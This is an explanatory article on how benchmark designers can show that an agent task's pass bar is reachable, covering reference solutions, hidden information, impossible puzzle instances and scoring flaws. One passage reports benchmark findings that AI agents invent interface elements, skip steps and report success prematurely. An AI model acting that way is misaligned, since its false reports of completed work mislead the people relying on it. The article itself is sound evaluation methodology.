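# Floor-achievability controls in agent benchmarks: showing that a task's minimum bar can be reached, and with what information

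## Tasks, floors and controls

An agent benchmark is a set of tasks for testing AI systems that act over many steps, running commands, reading the output and choosing what to do next. Each task has a pass condition or a minimum score, here called the floor. A system that falls short of the floor may lack some ability, but the floor may also have been unreachable because the instruction left out a needed fact, the time limit was too short, or the checking program rejected correct work. A floor-achievability control is a run by something other than the system under test (a script, a planner, a worked solution, a person or another AI agent), meant to show that the floor can be reached. The phrase is not an established term. Benchmark designers write of oracle solutions, reference policies, feasibility checks and positive controls, and mostly mean some version of this. "Control" here means a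 comparison run, as in a laboratory experiment, not a restraint on an AI system.

### The parts of a task

Suppose a benchmark author wants to know whether an AI system can repair a failed server. The author sets up a virtual machine with a small web shop on it and breaks the shop by filling the disk, changing a password in a configuration file, letting a security certificate expire, or stopping the database. The learner is the system under test, which may have trained on such tasks or may be a ready-made language model with tools. It receives a written instruction to find out why the shop has stopped answering and get it running again. Its actions are the commands it types, and its observations are the text each command prints. The environment is the whole machine, including the parts the learner never looks at. The budget is thirty commands. When the learner stops or the budget runs out,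 a program called the verifier requests the shop's front page and places a test order. The run passes if both work.

Real tasks have a similar structure. Harbor, a framework for running agent tasks, stores each task as a directory with an instruction, an environment and a test script that writes a numerical reward to a file. Meridian Labs' *Task Format*, a guide to the same layout, also lists a settings file with timeouts and limits on processor and memory, and an optional folder for a reference solution, which is the task author's own worked answer.

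The verifier in the server example checks the state of the shop, not what the learner claims to have done. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes the same distinction between a transcript, the full record of a run, and an outcome, the state of the environment at the end. A flight-booking agent may report that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. The guide also notes that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating a model together with its harness, the software that passes observations to the model and carries out its actions. A failure can therefore come from either one.

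A time limit alone can put a task's floor out of reach. *ORAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of 107 planning and optimization tasks, gives each agent 45 minutes to work and then runs the code it submits under a five-minute limit. A sound method that needs six minutes to find a good plan would therefore fail. In *Good Benchmarks*, an essay based on building tasks for the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench, Bercovich (2026) counts a task as solvable only if someone who knows exactly what to do could finish it within the time and resource limits.

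*Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) has tasks similar to the failed-server example. Agents look for the root cause of faults in cloud systems, and are tested partly on which diagnostic actions they choose and which logs they request. The paper notes that injecting the same fault into a live system twice, with the same settings, can produce two different failures, because severity, duration and reach also depend on what the system is doing at the time. Two agents, or an agent and a control, may therefore face different problems in separate live runs, and a control's success on a mild version of a fault is weak evidence about a severe one.

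### The floor and its look-alikes

The floor for a single run is the pass condition, such as the page loading and the order going through. For a whole benchmark, it may be a number, such as 80% of servers repaired. "Floor" also has related meanings that are easy to confuse with this one.

Some papers call the score of a random or idle agent the floor. In the server task, random typing would almost never repair anything, so that score is close to zero. If the learner only had to name the fault from a list of four, blind guessing would be right a quarter of the time, while the bar might still be 80%. The guessing score measures how much of the scale an agent can cover without any skill, and this can be a lot. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent that returned only empty responses on the airline tasks of τ-bench,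 a benchmark of simulated customer service. It passed 38% of them, more than the 35% passed by an agent built on the language model GPT-4o. Some of the tasks ask for things the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the benchmark counted an empty response as a correct refusal. A run that checks whether doing nothing scores zero is an empty control.

In statistics, a floor effect occurs when many subjects score at or near the lowest score a test can give. If four-year-olds take an adult intelligence test, most will score near the minimum even though their abilities differ a great deal. Agent benchmarks can have the same problem, since a benchmark cannot rank ten models that all score zero. A task's floor, by contrast, is the minimum bar set for that task, and it may be anywhere on the scale. If a task is scored only as pass or fail and no system could clear the bar, every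 system will get the lowest score, producing a floor effect.

The floor also differs from the best possible score. A delivery plan can respect every constraint and still waste fuel. *ORAgentBench* reports feasibility, a normalized quality score and the pass rate separately, which distinguishes meeting the bar from producing a good plan. A control needs only to meet the bar. A clumsy script that repairs the shop in twenty-nine commands shows that thirty are enough, without anyone having to find the shortest repair. But if the best possible score is below the floor, every run will fail, and the failures will give no information about the systems being tested.

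### Controls in the laboratory and the clinic

Laboratory scientists faced this problem long before anyone tested AI agents. They usually address it by running samples whose results are known beforehand alongside the samples of interest. These include negative controls, which should give no signal, and positive controls, which should give one.

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) test for the COVID-19 virus is a good example because its controls enter at different points. The test takes RNA, the virus's genetic material, from a swab, copies it many times, and detects a fluorescent glow if the virus was there. Each run includes a tube of pure water, which CDC describes as a check for contamination. If the water glows, clean samples might glow too. Each run also needs a positive control, for which the instructions for use from CDC (2023) specify laboratory-made RNA that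 should glow with every assay in the panel. If it stays dark, the chemicals or the machine have failed, and a patient's negative result is not evidence that the virus was absent.

That positive control is supplied as finished RNA, so it skips the step in which technicians extract RNA from the specimen. It would still glow if extraction had failed for every patient that day. The procedure therefore calls for another control, a preparation of human cells that laboratories obtain separately from the kit and put through extraction together with the patients' samples. A control tests only the stages it passes through. Likewise, a script that starts from a known diagnosis tests only the stages of an agent task that come after diagnosis.

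Clinical researchers call the property at stake assay sensitivity. FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), the US Food and Drug Administration's edition of an international guideline, defines it as a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. EMA's *ICH E10 Choice of control group in clinical trials* shows that the European regulator still lists the guideline as the version in force. If a new drug does no better than a placebo, the result alone does not show whether the drug is ineffective or the trial could not have detected an effect. Patients may have skipped their doses, or so many may have recovered without treatment that no drug had room to show an effect.

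Following a standard design does little to show that a trial could have detected an effect. The guideline lists conditions, among them depression, anxiety and angina, in which drugs that undoubtedly work still fail to beat placebo in many well-run trials. It recommends a trial with three groups, in which one takes the new drug, one takes the placebo, and one takes an older drug already known to work. If the older drug beats the placebo and the new one does not, the trial could detect an effect and the new drug failed to produce one. If neither beats the placebo, the trial has shown nothing about the new drug. The older drug is the positive control, and it is tested in the same trial as the new one, under the same conditions and over the same period.

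### Reading a zero

The argument carries over to benchmarks with little change. A learner that scores zero may lack the ability, or the task may have been unable to register it, so the zero is informative only if the floor could have been reached. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) explicitly makes the laboratory comparison. It treats the harness that runs and scores the agent as the measuring instrument, and the score as a property of that instrument. In the benchmark the paper audits, the checking program replayed the reference solution in the same environment to work out the correct end state, and then never undid its changes. A harness that scored a run after the session had closed therefore credited the agent with the reference solution's work, and an agent that did nothing would presumably have scored very well.

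Zhu and colleagues define task validity as the general condition that a task should be solvable if and only if the agent has the ability under test. A task can violate this condition by having shortcuts, which let incapable agents pass, or by being impossible, which makes capable agents fail. They recommend, among other things, an automatic solver to show that the task is configured correctly. Some benchmarks require one before accepting a task. *ContractBench* (2026) admitted its 33 tasks only after a reference solution had passed the verifier on each, and every reference solution passed on all ten generated versions of its task.

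Anthropic's rule of thumb is that when a frontier model fails every one of many attempts at a task, the usual cause is a broken task rather than an incapable agent. This is a practitioner's judgement with no count behind it, and it will fit a hastily written internal test better than a benchmark that many people have reviewed. It is still a useful reminder that a score of zero doesn't always show a limit of the model.

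According to the clinical guideline, when one treatment beats another, that result is itself proof that the trial could detect a difference. Likewise, once any learner has honestly passed a task, we don't need a separate control to show that a learner with the same information, tools and budget could pass it. Floor-achievability controls are therefore most useful for tasks that every learner fails. The guideline also cautions that two treatments will look alike if neither worked in the trial. Similarly, if two models both score zero on a task that is not known to be feasible, the tie doesn't show that they are equally capable.

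The analogy is weak in one respect. In a trial, the patients on the older drug and those on the new one come from the same population, and the guideline asks that the groups be alike in everything that could affect the outcome except the treatment. Benchmark controls often fall far short of that standard, most often because they have more information than the agent being tested. Anthropic describes a fault found in an audit of Terminal-Bench, where a task asks for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests look for it at one particular path. In the same guide, Anthropic holds that a reference solution that passes every grader proves the task solvable. But the task's author knows the path, so the author's solution saves the file there and passes, while the agent has no way to know it. The solution proves that some sequence of actions satisfies the verifier, but not that an agent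 with only the instruction and the machine in front of it could have found that sequence except by luck.

### What the learner can see

A task is partially observable if the learner is not shown some of the facts that affect success. Those facts are called the hidden state. In most card games, for example, the hidden state includes the other players' hands, and a good player works out what they probably hold from the cards already played. On the failed server, the hidden state is which of the four faults the author planted. The learner can uncover a full disk by running a command that lists free disk space, but it has to think of looking and use an action to do so.

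A policy is a rule that picks the next action from everything observed so far. For example, a policy might start by checking the disk, then delete old logs if the disk is full or check whether the database is running if it isn't. In a partially observable task, a policy may use only what has been observed, so it must treat two servers the same way if they have looked identical so far, even if one has a full disk and the other an expired certificate.

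Two scripts could serve as controls for the server task. One runs a prewritten repair for the fault that the task author planted on this machine. The other starts from the instruction, runs diagnostic commands, reads the output and repairs whatever it finds. Both leave the shop working and pass the verifier, but Bercovich accepts only the diagnosing script as a proper reference solution for this sort of task. He argues that a solution that jumps straight to the repair may rely on facts missing from the instruction, and gives the example of an encryption task whose solution already has the key.

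Suppose the four faults are equally likely, one command confirms or rules out one fault, and each repair takes two commands. If the budget is cut from thirty commands to three, the script with the built-in repair still succeeds on every server, because it needs only two. A learner has room for only one check before the repair. The check finds the fault a quarter of the time. Otherwise the learner must guess among the remaining three faults, and it is right a third of the time, which adds another quarter. No learner's policy can therefore repair more than half the servers on average. If the floor is 80%, the script clears it, but no learner can be expected to, however capable. With a budget of five commands, a learner can also repair every server, because three checks always identify the fault and leave two commands for the repair.

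The script's perfect record on the three-command server shows only that the script can reach the floor. A benchmark author who used the script as a positive control and then saw every model fail would wrongly conclude that the models could have reached the floor too. Before interpreting those failures, the author needs to know whose success would show that the learner could have succeeded.

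## What it takes to show that a floor can be reached

A claim that a floor is reachable may be about one instance of a task (such as one server with one planted fault), every instance, or how often a system would pass within its budget. A control may establish one of these claims without establishing the others, so it helps to distinguish them.

- The instance claim: some sequence of actions passes this instance.
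- The policy claim: a single policy passes every instance the learner may face.
- The rate claim: a single policy passes at the required rate, within the learner's budget.

Each claim is generally stronger than the one before it, except when the floor is below 100%. If the bar is 80% of servers repaired, the rate claim allows a policy to fail on a fifth of them, which the policy claim does not. But only the rate claim accounts for the budget, and a benchmark author needs to establish that claim before blaming a model for a low score.

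### A password that nobody supplies

Suppose a task asks an agent to log in to an account protected by a six-digit code. Each run uses a new random code, which is not in the instruction or on the machine. The account locks after three wrong attempts.

The instance claim is true here, because if the code is 402917, typing 402917 passes. It would also be true of a password with forty random characters, because the learner might type the right string by luck. The claim holds for almost any task whose verifier accepts some input, so it is very little evidence that the task is fair.

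The claim that one policy passes every instance is false. The learner sees the same login screen every time and can try three codes out of a million, so no policy passes with a probability above 0.0003%. Every instance still has a sequence that passes, because we can choose that sequence after looking at the code, whereas we must fix a policy before anyone draws the code.

If the author removes the lockout, a policy that counts up from 000000 will eventually open every account, so the policy claim becomes true. But with a budget of a thousand attempts, it opens only one account in a thousand, so the rate claim still fails for any ordinary floor. If the author instead leaves the code in a text file on the machine, a policy that searches the files and enters the code it finds will pass every time in a few commands, and all three claims hold. The author's own script has the code written into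 it and passes in every version, so its success doesn't show whether a version is fair or hopeless.

The rate also stops a floor from counting as reachable when a policy could pass only by luck. A program that types random digits is a policy too, and it has some chance of opening each account. If some chance of passing were enough, that program would make the floor reachable on every instance.

### What a pass proves, and what a failure proves

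A script that passes an instance proves that a passing sequence of actions exists, no matter how the author found it. The proof covers only the information, tools and budget that the script had. It also assumes that the checking program is correct, since a script that passes by exploiting a fault in that program shows only that the fault can be exploited.

One pass supports the instance claim and little else. The policy claim requires the same control to pass on many instances without being adjusted in between. Each reference solution in ContractBench passed ten generated versions of its task, which partly supports a policy claim. The rate claim needs many repeated runs. Ten straight passes are not firm evidence that a control clears a floor of 80%, because a control with a true pass rate of 74% has about a one-in-twenty chance of passing all ten independent runs.

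A failing run proves much less than a passing one. The script may have a bug or the planner may be poor, and another control might still pass. Failure shows that a floor is out of reach only if the control is optimal, meaning that nothing with the same information and budget could do better, or if the search behind it covered every possibility. A mathematical argument can also show that a floor is out of reach. In the server example with three commands, simple arithmetic covered every policy the learner could follow, without anyone having to run them.

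For a small puzzle, an exhaustive search can prove that the goal is unreachable, which failed attempts alone cannot do. In the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, equal numbers of each must cross a river in a small boat, and the cannibals may never outnumber the missionaries where any missionaries are present. *River Crossing Problems* (Efimova, 2018) proves that four of each cannot cross in a boat for two. There are 26 permitted arrangements of people and boat. Four of them connect to no others, and the other 22 form two separate groups of eleven. The starting arrangement is in one group and the goal is in the other, so no sequence of crossings leads from start to goal.

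### River Crossing: a floor out of reach

A dispute in June 2025 concerned this puzzle. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a study from Apple, tested reasoning models, which are language models that write out their reasoning at length before they answer. It used four puzzles that could be made larger step by step, with 25 samples per model at each size. Beyond a certain size, accuracy fell to about zero on every puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues took this as evidence of a basic limit in how such models reason.

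One of the puzzles, River Crossing, has N actors and their N agents. No actor may be with another actor's agent, on a bank or in the boat, unless the actor's own agent is there too. The study used a two-person boat for two or three pairs and a three-person boat for more than three.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment that Lawsen says was written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus, pointed out that six or more actor-agent pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three. Apple's study had counted every failure on those instances against the models. Lawsen cites Efimova's result, which concerns interchangeable missionaries and cannibals rather than named pairs, but it also rules out a solution to Apple's puzzle. Wherever agents are present in Apple's puzzle, each actor there must be with their own agent, so actors never outnumber agents. Any solution would therefore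 also solve Efimova's puzzle, with agents as missionaries and actors as cannibals, and Efimova's puzzle has no solution with six of each and a boat for three.

The fact was already known and easy to check. *LLM+AL* (2025) reproduces McCarthy's 1998 list of variations on the puzzle, including one which notes that with a boat for three, five pairs can cross but not six. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the number of raw states for n pairs as 2^(2n+1), or 8,192 for six pairs. An ordinary computer can search that many in moments. A later puzzle study, *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026), checked which sizes were solvable before testing and chose its boat sizes accordingly.

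In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the instances with six or more pairs. They explain that those sizes need a four-person boat, which changes the structure of the puzzle and makes it a worse test of planning. They do not say plainly that the dropped instances had no solution. Their stronger reply is that most of the models' performance had already collapsed at three pairs, where an eleven-move solution exists. The impossible instances therefore spoiled the results for larger puzzles but can't explain the failures on smaller ones.

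In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues reran the puzzle using only solvable instances. They ran a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten times on each configuration, using Apple's prompts with minor changes. The model reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat that held four, and did worst with four or five pairs and a boat that held three.

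The result with 100 pairs is less impressive than it sounds, because a boat with four seats allows a simple repeating solution. Two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back, until everyone is across after 197 crossings. Both banks hold only complete pairs after each crossing, so the safety rule is never broken. This supports Apple's remark that a boat for four makes a poor test. It also shows that the number of pairs is a bad measure of difficulty, which is a reason not to plot accuracy against it.

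Gemini 2.5 Pro also had little trouble with the puzzles that use a two-person boat, including the three-pair puzzle that most of the models Apple tested had failed. It worked from nearly the same text, so its success shows that a language model could reach the floor at three pairs. The failures Apple recorded there therefore do count against the models that failed.

### Solutions too long to print

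The dispute also covered the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves. Every size has a solution, and a few lines of code can produce it, so the instance claim and the policy claim are both true.

But the models had to print the full list of moves, and their output could not exceed 64,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write. Lawsen counts about ten tokens per move. Twelve disks take 4,095 moves, or about 41,000 tokens, but thirteen take 8,191 moves, or about 82,000 tokens, which is over the limit. The rate claim is therefore false from thirteen disks upwards, and a score of zero there shows nothing about reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed all sizes above twelve disks.

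The models had begun to fail at seven or eight disks, though, which Lawsen acknowledges is well inside the limit. An earlier version of his comment had put the limit at six or seven disks by assuming that the models had to write out much more of their working, but he withdrew that assumption after readers objected. His remaining explanation is that the models choose to stop early, and he cites an output in which one breaks off "to avoid making this too long".

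Output limits can explain why a list of moves stops short, but not why it contains a wrong move. Shojaee and colleagues report that with eight disks, which take 255 moves, the first error typically came at around move 40. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested the explanation directly by asking for only a few moves at a time, continuing from where the model had stopped, which kept each answer short. Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed at around eight disks. Output limits explain the failures on the largest puzzles, but on this evidence they don't explain those at eight disks.

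Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for fifteen disks. He reports very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, but warns that he ran too few trials for firm statistics. His test replaces the original floor, which was to carry out hundreds of moves without a mistake, with writing a famous recursive program that a model may well have memorized. Shojaee and colleagues had already found that models did no better when the prompt contained the algorithm. The two results are compatible, because the models know the procedure but fail to execute it at length.

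### A floor that is too low

A floor can also be so low that a system passes without the ability the task is meant to test. A reference solution will not reveal this, because a good solution would pass both a lenient check and a strict one. Under Zhu and colleagues' definition, a task is valid when a system can pass it if and only if the system has the ability being tested. A reference solution helps establish the "if" part by showing that the task can be solved. Testing the "only if" part requires running a system that lacks the ability and checking that it fails.

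The agent that returned empty responses on τ-bench was a run of this kind. On the tasks it passed, the verifier checks only that the database has not changed, so an empty response passes. The agent passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. Another trivial agent, which dumped all the data it could reach into its answer, passed slightly more, at 40% and 9.6%. Requiring several passes in a row doesn't prevent this, because an agent that does nothing gets the same result every time.

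Zhu and colleagues recommend an automatic solver in item T.9 of their Agentic Benchmark Checklist. Six of the ten well-known benchmarks they assessed met this item.

| Benchmark | Meets T.9 | What counted as the solver |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer | Yes | Existing patches to the software |
| SWE-bench Verified | Yes | Developers' pull requests on GitHub |
| Cybench | Yes | A solver included with the benchmark |
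| τ-bench | Yes | A reference solution for each task |
| MLE-bench | Yes | Any solution on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions |
| KernelBench | Yes | The existing PyTorch implementation |
| BIRD, WebArena, GAIA, OSWorld | No | None |

T.9 doesn't restrict what the solver may know, so a solver that reads the answer from a file meets it as well as one that works from the instruction alone. The assessment also doesn't check whether the solver worked within the agent's budget, or even whether it reached the floor. KernelBench requires code that is both correct and faster than the PyTorch version supplied with the task. The PyTorch version is certainly correct, but it can't be faster than itself, so it doesn't show that the speed requirement can be met. Kaggle competitors worked on their own schedules and hardware, and "any solution" includes the last-place entry even if the floor is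 a high place on the leaderboard.

τ-bench meets T.9 too, in spite of its empty passes. A separate item asks whether a benchmark reports the results of trivial agents, and only one of the ten did so: GAIA, which included a plain search engine. Running an agent that does nothing costs almost nothing, so this is hard to excuse.

The benchmarks without a solver may still be feasible. Human experts had confirmed that every OSWorld task was solvable, for example. Websites then changed their layouts and addresses, and Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section no longer worked. This lowered a leading open-source agent's measured success rate on that section by 28 percentage points. A human check at release shows only that the floor was reachable then, whereas an automatic solver can be rerun before each evaluation to catch such breakage.

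### Tasks made impossible on purpose

Some authors build tasks that no one can complete, to test whether an agent notices. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) reports that agents often instead invent buttons that are not on the screen, fill in the wrong fields, skip steps they can't carry out or report success too early. They do this even when the obstacle is obvious and they can report that the task is infeasible.

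On such a task the floor is a correct refusal, so that refusal has to be achievable. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) treats feasibility as a property of the task and its environment, and success as also depending on the agent. It sorts the tasks that call for refusal into three groups: infeasible tasks, where something necessary is missing from the start; ambiguous tasks, where the requirements conflict or leave too much open; and traps, where an input looks usable but has an obstacle that appears only during the work. In each case the agent should stop and name the problem. A control for a trap therefore has to find the obstacle by working on the task. If its author has told it where the obstacle is, its refusal does not show that a learner could have found the obstacle in time.

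It is also hard to be sure that a task is impossible. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) presents an automated method that runs several agents on ordinary tasks with a fixed set of tools, then removes the tools used in every successful run of a task. This is a sensible way to produce many tasks meant to be impossible, but it shows only that no recorded run succeeded without those tools. An agent might still find another route, and a verifier that accepts only a refusal would then fail it for solving the task. The risk is greatest when there are few successful runs, because a tool may then appear in all of them by coincidence.

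An agent that refuses everything would get full marks on a benchmark with only impossible tasks, so the benchmark also needs feasible tasks, on which refusing fails. The verifier should also require the agent to name the obstacle, which would have kept the silent agent from passing on τ-bench. Under these conditions, even River Crossing with six pairs could have been a fair task. But Apple's prompt asked for a complete list of moves and the simulator checked only moves, so a model that correctly answered that no crossing exists could not pass.

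## Why a control that sees hidden facts proves less

The River Crossing prompt gives the full rules and starting position, so an exhaustive search and a language model begin with the same facts. If the search finds no solution, none exists. In the failed-server task, however, the author's prewritten repair starts from the fact the learner has to discover. A control that uses facts the learner is not given is a privileged control. During the run, an observation-matched control receives only the observations the learner receives. Both may satisfy the same verifier, but a pass by the privileged control does not show that any learner could have passed.

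### The argument, step by step

The argument needs a name for the best score anyone could get under given conditions. Alzahrani (2026), in *Verify Claims, Not Scores*, supplies one in an audit of an automated investment agent. Let I stand for the information a policy may use and A for the actions open to it, including any limit on their number. The attainable value is then

J*(I,A) = sup J(π), over every policy π that uses only I and acts only within A.

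J(π) is the average score of policy π over the instances it may face. "Sup" is short for supremum, the smallest number that no policy's score exceeds, which in ordinary tasks is the best policy's score. On the server with a budget of three commands, the attainable value is 50% for a learner and 100% for a policy that starts with the diagnosis.

Suppose a benchmark sets a floor F and a privileged control clears it. Three premises bear on whether a learner could clear it too.

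- A learner can be expected to reach F only if the attainable value for the learner's information and actions is at least F.
- No control can score above the attainable value for its own information and actions.
- Adding information or actions never lowers the attainable value.

If a control that sees hidden facts passes, then a value of at least the floor, F, is attainable with those facts. The learner has less information, so the best value it can attain is no higher than the best attainable with the hidden facts, and may be below F. The control's pass therefore doesn't show that the learner could have passed, even if the control never makes a mistake.

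If a control has no more information and no more actions than the learner, its pass shows that the learner's attainable value is at least F. The control's score is at most its own attainable value, which in this case is at most the learner's. A script that repairs the server without reading any of the output is therefore at least as good evidence as one that reads everything the learner can read.

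A privileged control can also prove that a floor is out of reach if it is the best possible policy with the hidden facts. If that policy misses the floor, every learner without those facts will miss it too.

Alzahrani gives a short proof of the premise that extra information never lowers the attainable value. An agent with more information can ignore the extra facts and follow any policy it could have followed with less. Similarly, an agent given extra actions need not take them. Adding information or actions can therefore only enlarge the set of available policies, so the best one is at least as good as before.

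The proof assumes that an agent can ignore the extra information without using any resources. A language model with a limited context may have to use tokens reading a long log file before it can tell that the log is useless. Adding the log then leaves fewer tokens for the task, which may lower the attainable value.

The premise concerns the best policy, but a particular agent may well do worse with more information. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for thirteen language-model agents on TERMS-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent haggles over a price with a simulated buyer or seller. The simulated counterparts in each pair followed the same bargaining rules, but one's tone reflected how hard it bargained and the other's was always neutral. All thirteen agents got a smaller share of the available gains from the counterparts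 with the informative tone, by between 0.9 and 6.3 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero for nine of them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that friendly messages led the agents to concede too much.

This makes it risky to measure how useful a hidden fact is by giving it to the learner and comparing scores. If the score does not rise, the fact may be useless, or the learner may be unable to use it.

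### Two doors

A variation on the tiger problem shows how far apart the two attainable values can be. In the original problem (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998), an agent may listen for a tiger before opening one of two doors. In this version, a coin toss decides which door hides a prize, the learner may open only one door, and the floor is a 90% success rate.

A control that can see the prize opens the right door every time and scores 100%. A learner with no information about the prize's location scores 50%, whichever door it opens. Suppose the learner may listen before it opens a door, and each listen independently points to the correct door with probability 85%.

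With one listen, the best policy is to open the door the sound points to, which succeeds 85% of the time. A second listen doesn't raise the success rate. If the two listens agree, the learner opens the door it would have opened after the first, and if they disagree, the evidence is evenly balanced and the learner has to guess at random. The success rate is 0.85² for two correct listens plus half of 2 × 0.85 × 0.15 for the ties, which is again 85%.

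A third listen breaks the ties. The learner opens the door that at least two of the three listens point to, and succeeds with probability 0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15, or 93.9%.

| Listens allowed | Control that sees the prize | Best possible learner | Is the 90% floor reachable for the learner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | No |
| 1 | 100% | 85% | No |
| 2 | 100% | 85% | No |
| 3 | 100% | 93.9% | Yes |

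The control's score is the same in every row, so it cannot show which budgets are fair. More runs of the control would support the claim about its own rate, but would not show what rate a learner could reach.

As with the six-digit code, the control chooses its action after the draw, while a learner that gets no clue about the draw must use one policy for every case. In general, the average of the best results for each instance is at least as high as the best average that one policy can reach, and it can be much higher if the policy cannot tell the instances apart.

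The same difference matters in research on training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) studies agents that learn the wrong goal, such as a simulated mouse that learns to run to the corner where the cheese usually is. The researchers train policies to keep regret low, where regret is the shortfall from the best policy for the particular maze. In their main analysis, the policy can see which maze it is in, so it could in principle match the best policy in every maze. They note that in partially observable environments, their guarantee has to allow for the least regret that a fixed policy can achieve.

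The two-door example shows why that allowance is needed. Without any listens, a learner that opens the left door with probability x falls short on average by 1 − x when the prize is on the left and by x when it is on the right. At least one of these shortfalls is always a half or more, so no learner can guarantee a regret below 50 percentage points. A trainer should count regret against a policy only to the extent that it exceeds this minimum.

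### Splitting the gap

When a learner scores less than a privileged control, part of the difference may be the learner's fault and part may be due to the missing facts. Ouerdane, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality*, separate the two parts by placing a third value between the two scores, namely the best score reachable with the learner's own observations. They work with costs, where lower is better. For scores, where higher is better, their equation becomes

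J*(full) − J(learner) = [J*(full) − J*(observed)] + [J*(observed) − J(learner)].

J*(full) is the best value a policy can attain when it sees the whole state, and J*(observed) is the best it can attain when it sees only what the learner sees. The difference between them is the information penalty, which no learner can remove. The difference between J*(observed) and the value the learner actually attains is the learning gap, which a better learner could close.

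Suppose two learners each score 80% on the two-door task, one with a single listen and the other with three. Each is 20 points behind the control that sees the prize. With one listen, 15 of those points are information penalty and 5 are learning gap. With three, about 6 are information penalty and 14 are learning gap. A benchmark that reports only the distance to the privileged control would rate the two learners equally, although the first is much closer to the best score possible with the information it had.

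Ouerdane and colleagues include past rewards in the learner's history because a reward can carry information about the hidden state. Likewise, if an agent can submit work repeatedly and see a score each time, those scores are observations, and a control without them has less information than the agent.

Ouerdane and colleagues work out the penalty for a standard control problem, the linear-quadratic-Gaussian regulator. In their version, the state has two components that behave like the position and velocity of an object on a line. The controller pushes the object at each step, small random disturbances also move it, and the loss rises with the squares of the position, the velocity and the push. A controller with full information reads both components exactly, while the learner's sensors report them with random error.

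The best policy for the learner is known exactly. A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining noisy readings with a prediction from earlier ones, estimates the position and velocity. The controller then applies to this estimate the same rule it would use with perfect sensors. Errors in the estimate cause wrong pushes, which add to the cost at every step. The information penalty is the discounted sum of these added costs. It grows with the uncertainty that remains after filtering, and is zero if the sensors are perfect. Ouerdane and colleagues give a formula for the penalty but no numerical example, so their result doesn't show how large it tends to be.

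### When a privileged pass is enough

If a privileged control passes without needing the hidden fact, it does show that the floor is reachable. Suppose a script for the failed server deletes old logs, restores the configuration file, renews the certificate and restarts the database, in that order, whatever the fault. At two commands per repair, it uses eight of the thirty commands and fixes any of the four faults, assuming the unnecessary repairs do no harm. The author may have known which fault was present, but the script's actions don't depend on it, so a learner could take the same actions without the diagnosis.

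A control script can use a hidden fact even if it contains no instruction to look it up. If a task has only one instance, a script with the password written into it performs the same actions every time, yet those actions depend entirely on the password. The author therefore has to check whether the script would still pass if the hidden fact were different. A direct test is to change the fault, the password or the file path and rerun the script unchanged.

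A privileged pass can also suffice if the learner can find the hidden fact and still has enough budget left to act on it, as on the server with five commands. If the learner can find the fact with probability p and the control's actions work with probability c, the learner's attainable value is at least p + c − 1, because in the worst case the two kinds of failure never happen together. For example, if the diagnosis is right 95% of the time and the repair works 97% of the time, the learner can succeed at least 92% of the time. The search must also leave the environment as the control found it, so the argument fails if a check locks the account or overwrites the damaged file.

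Sometimes the information penalty can be no larger than the effort of finding out the hidden fact. In *AquaMend* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot pours water between cups and relies on beliefs such as which cup is least full. Someone may secretly add water, or a sensor may drift, and an alarm then makes one of those beliefs suspect. The robot can carry on, undo the actions that relied on the belief, or measure again.

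Let q be the probability that the belief is wrong, B the cost of undoing, L the loss from leaving a wrong belief uncorrected, and r the cost of a measurement that shows whether the belief is wrong. Liu and colleagues show that, if the suspect beliefs are independent and their costs can be added separately, the robot should choose the option with the lowest expected cost: carrying on (qL), undoing at once (B), or measuring first (r + q × min(B, L)). A policy given this information in advance would have an expected cost of only q × min(B, L). Measuring first adds r to that, so the information penalty is at most r.

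For example, let q be 0.3, B be 10 and L be 20. A policy that knows the truth has an average loss of 3. If measuring adds 2 to the loss, the robot should measure, and its average loss is 5, so the penalty is 2. If measuring adds 4, the robot should carry on without measuring, and its average loss is 6, so the penalty is 3. An author who knows that finding the hidden fact adds little to the loss can therefore rely on a privileged control that clears the floor by more than that amount.

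This limit depends on a measurement that removes all doubt. In the two-door task, the learner never becomes certain, however many times it listens, so a small part of the penalty always remains.

### Reference policies that are not upper bounds

A privileged reference's score is a ceiling for other agents only if the reference makes the best possible use of what it knows. Benchmark authors often call such a reference an oracle and treat its score as a ceiling. In the pouring example, suppose that the penalty for undoing is 10, but the penalty for leaving a wrong belief uncorrected is now only 5. An oracle that always undoes when the belief is wrong has an average penalty of 3. A robot that knows nothing and always carries on has an average penalty of 1.5. The robot does better with less information because the oracle follows a bad rule.

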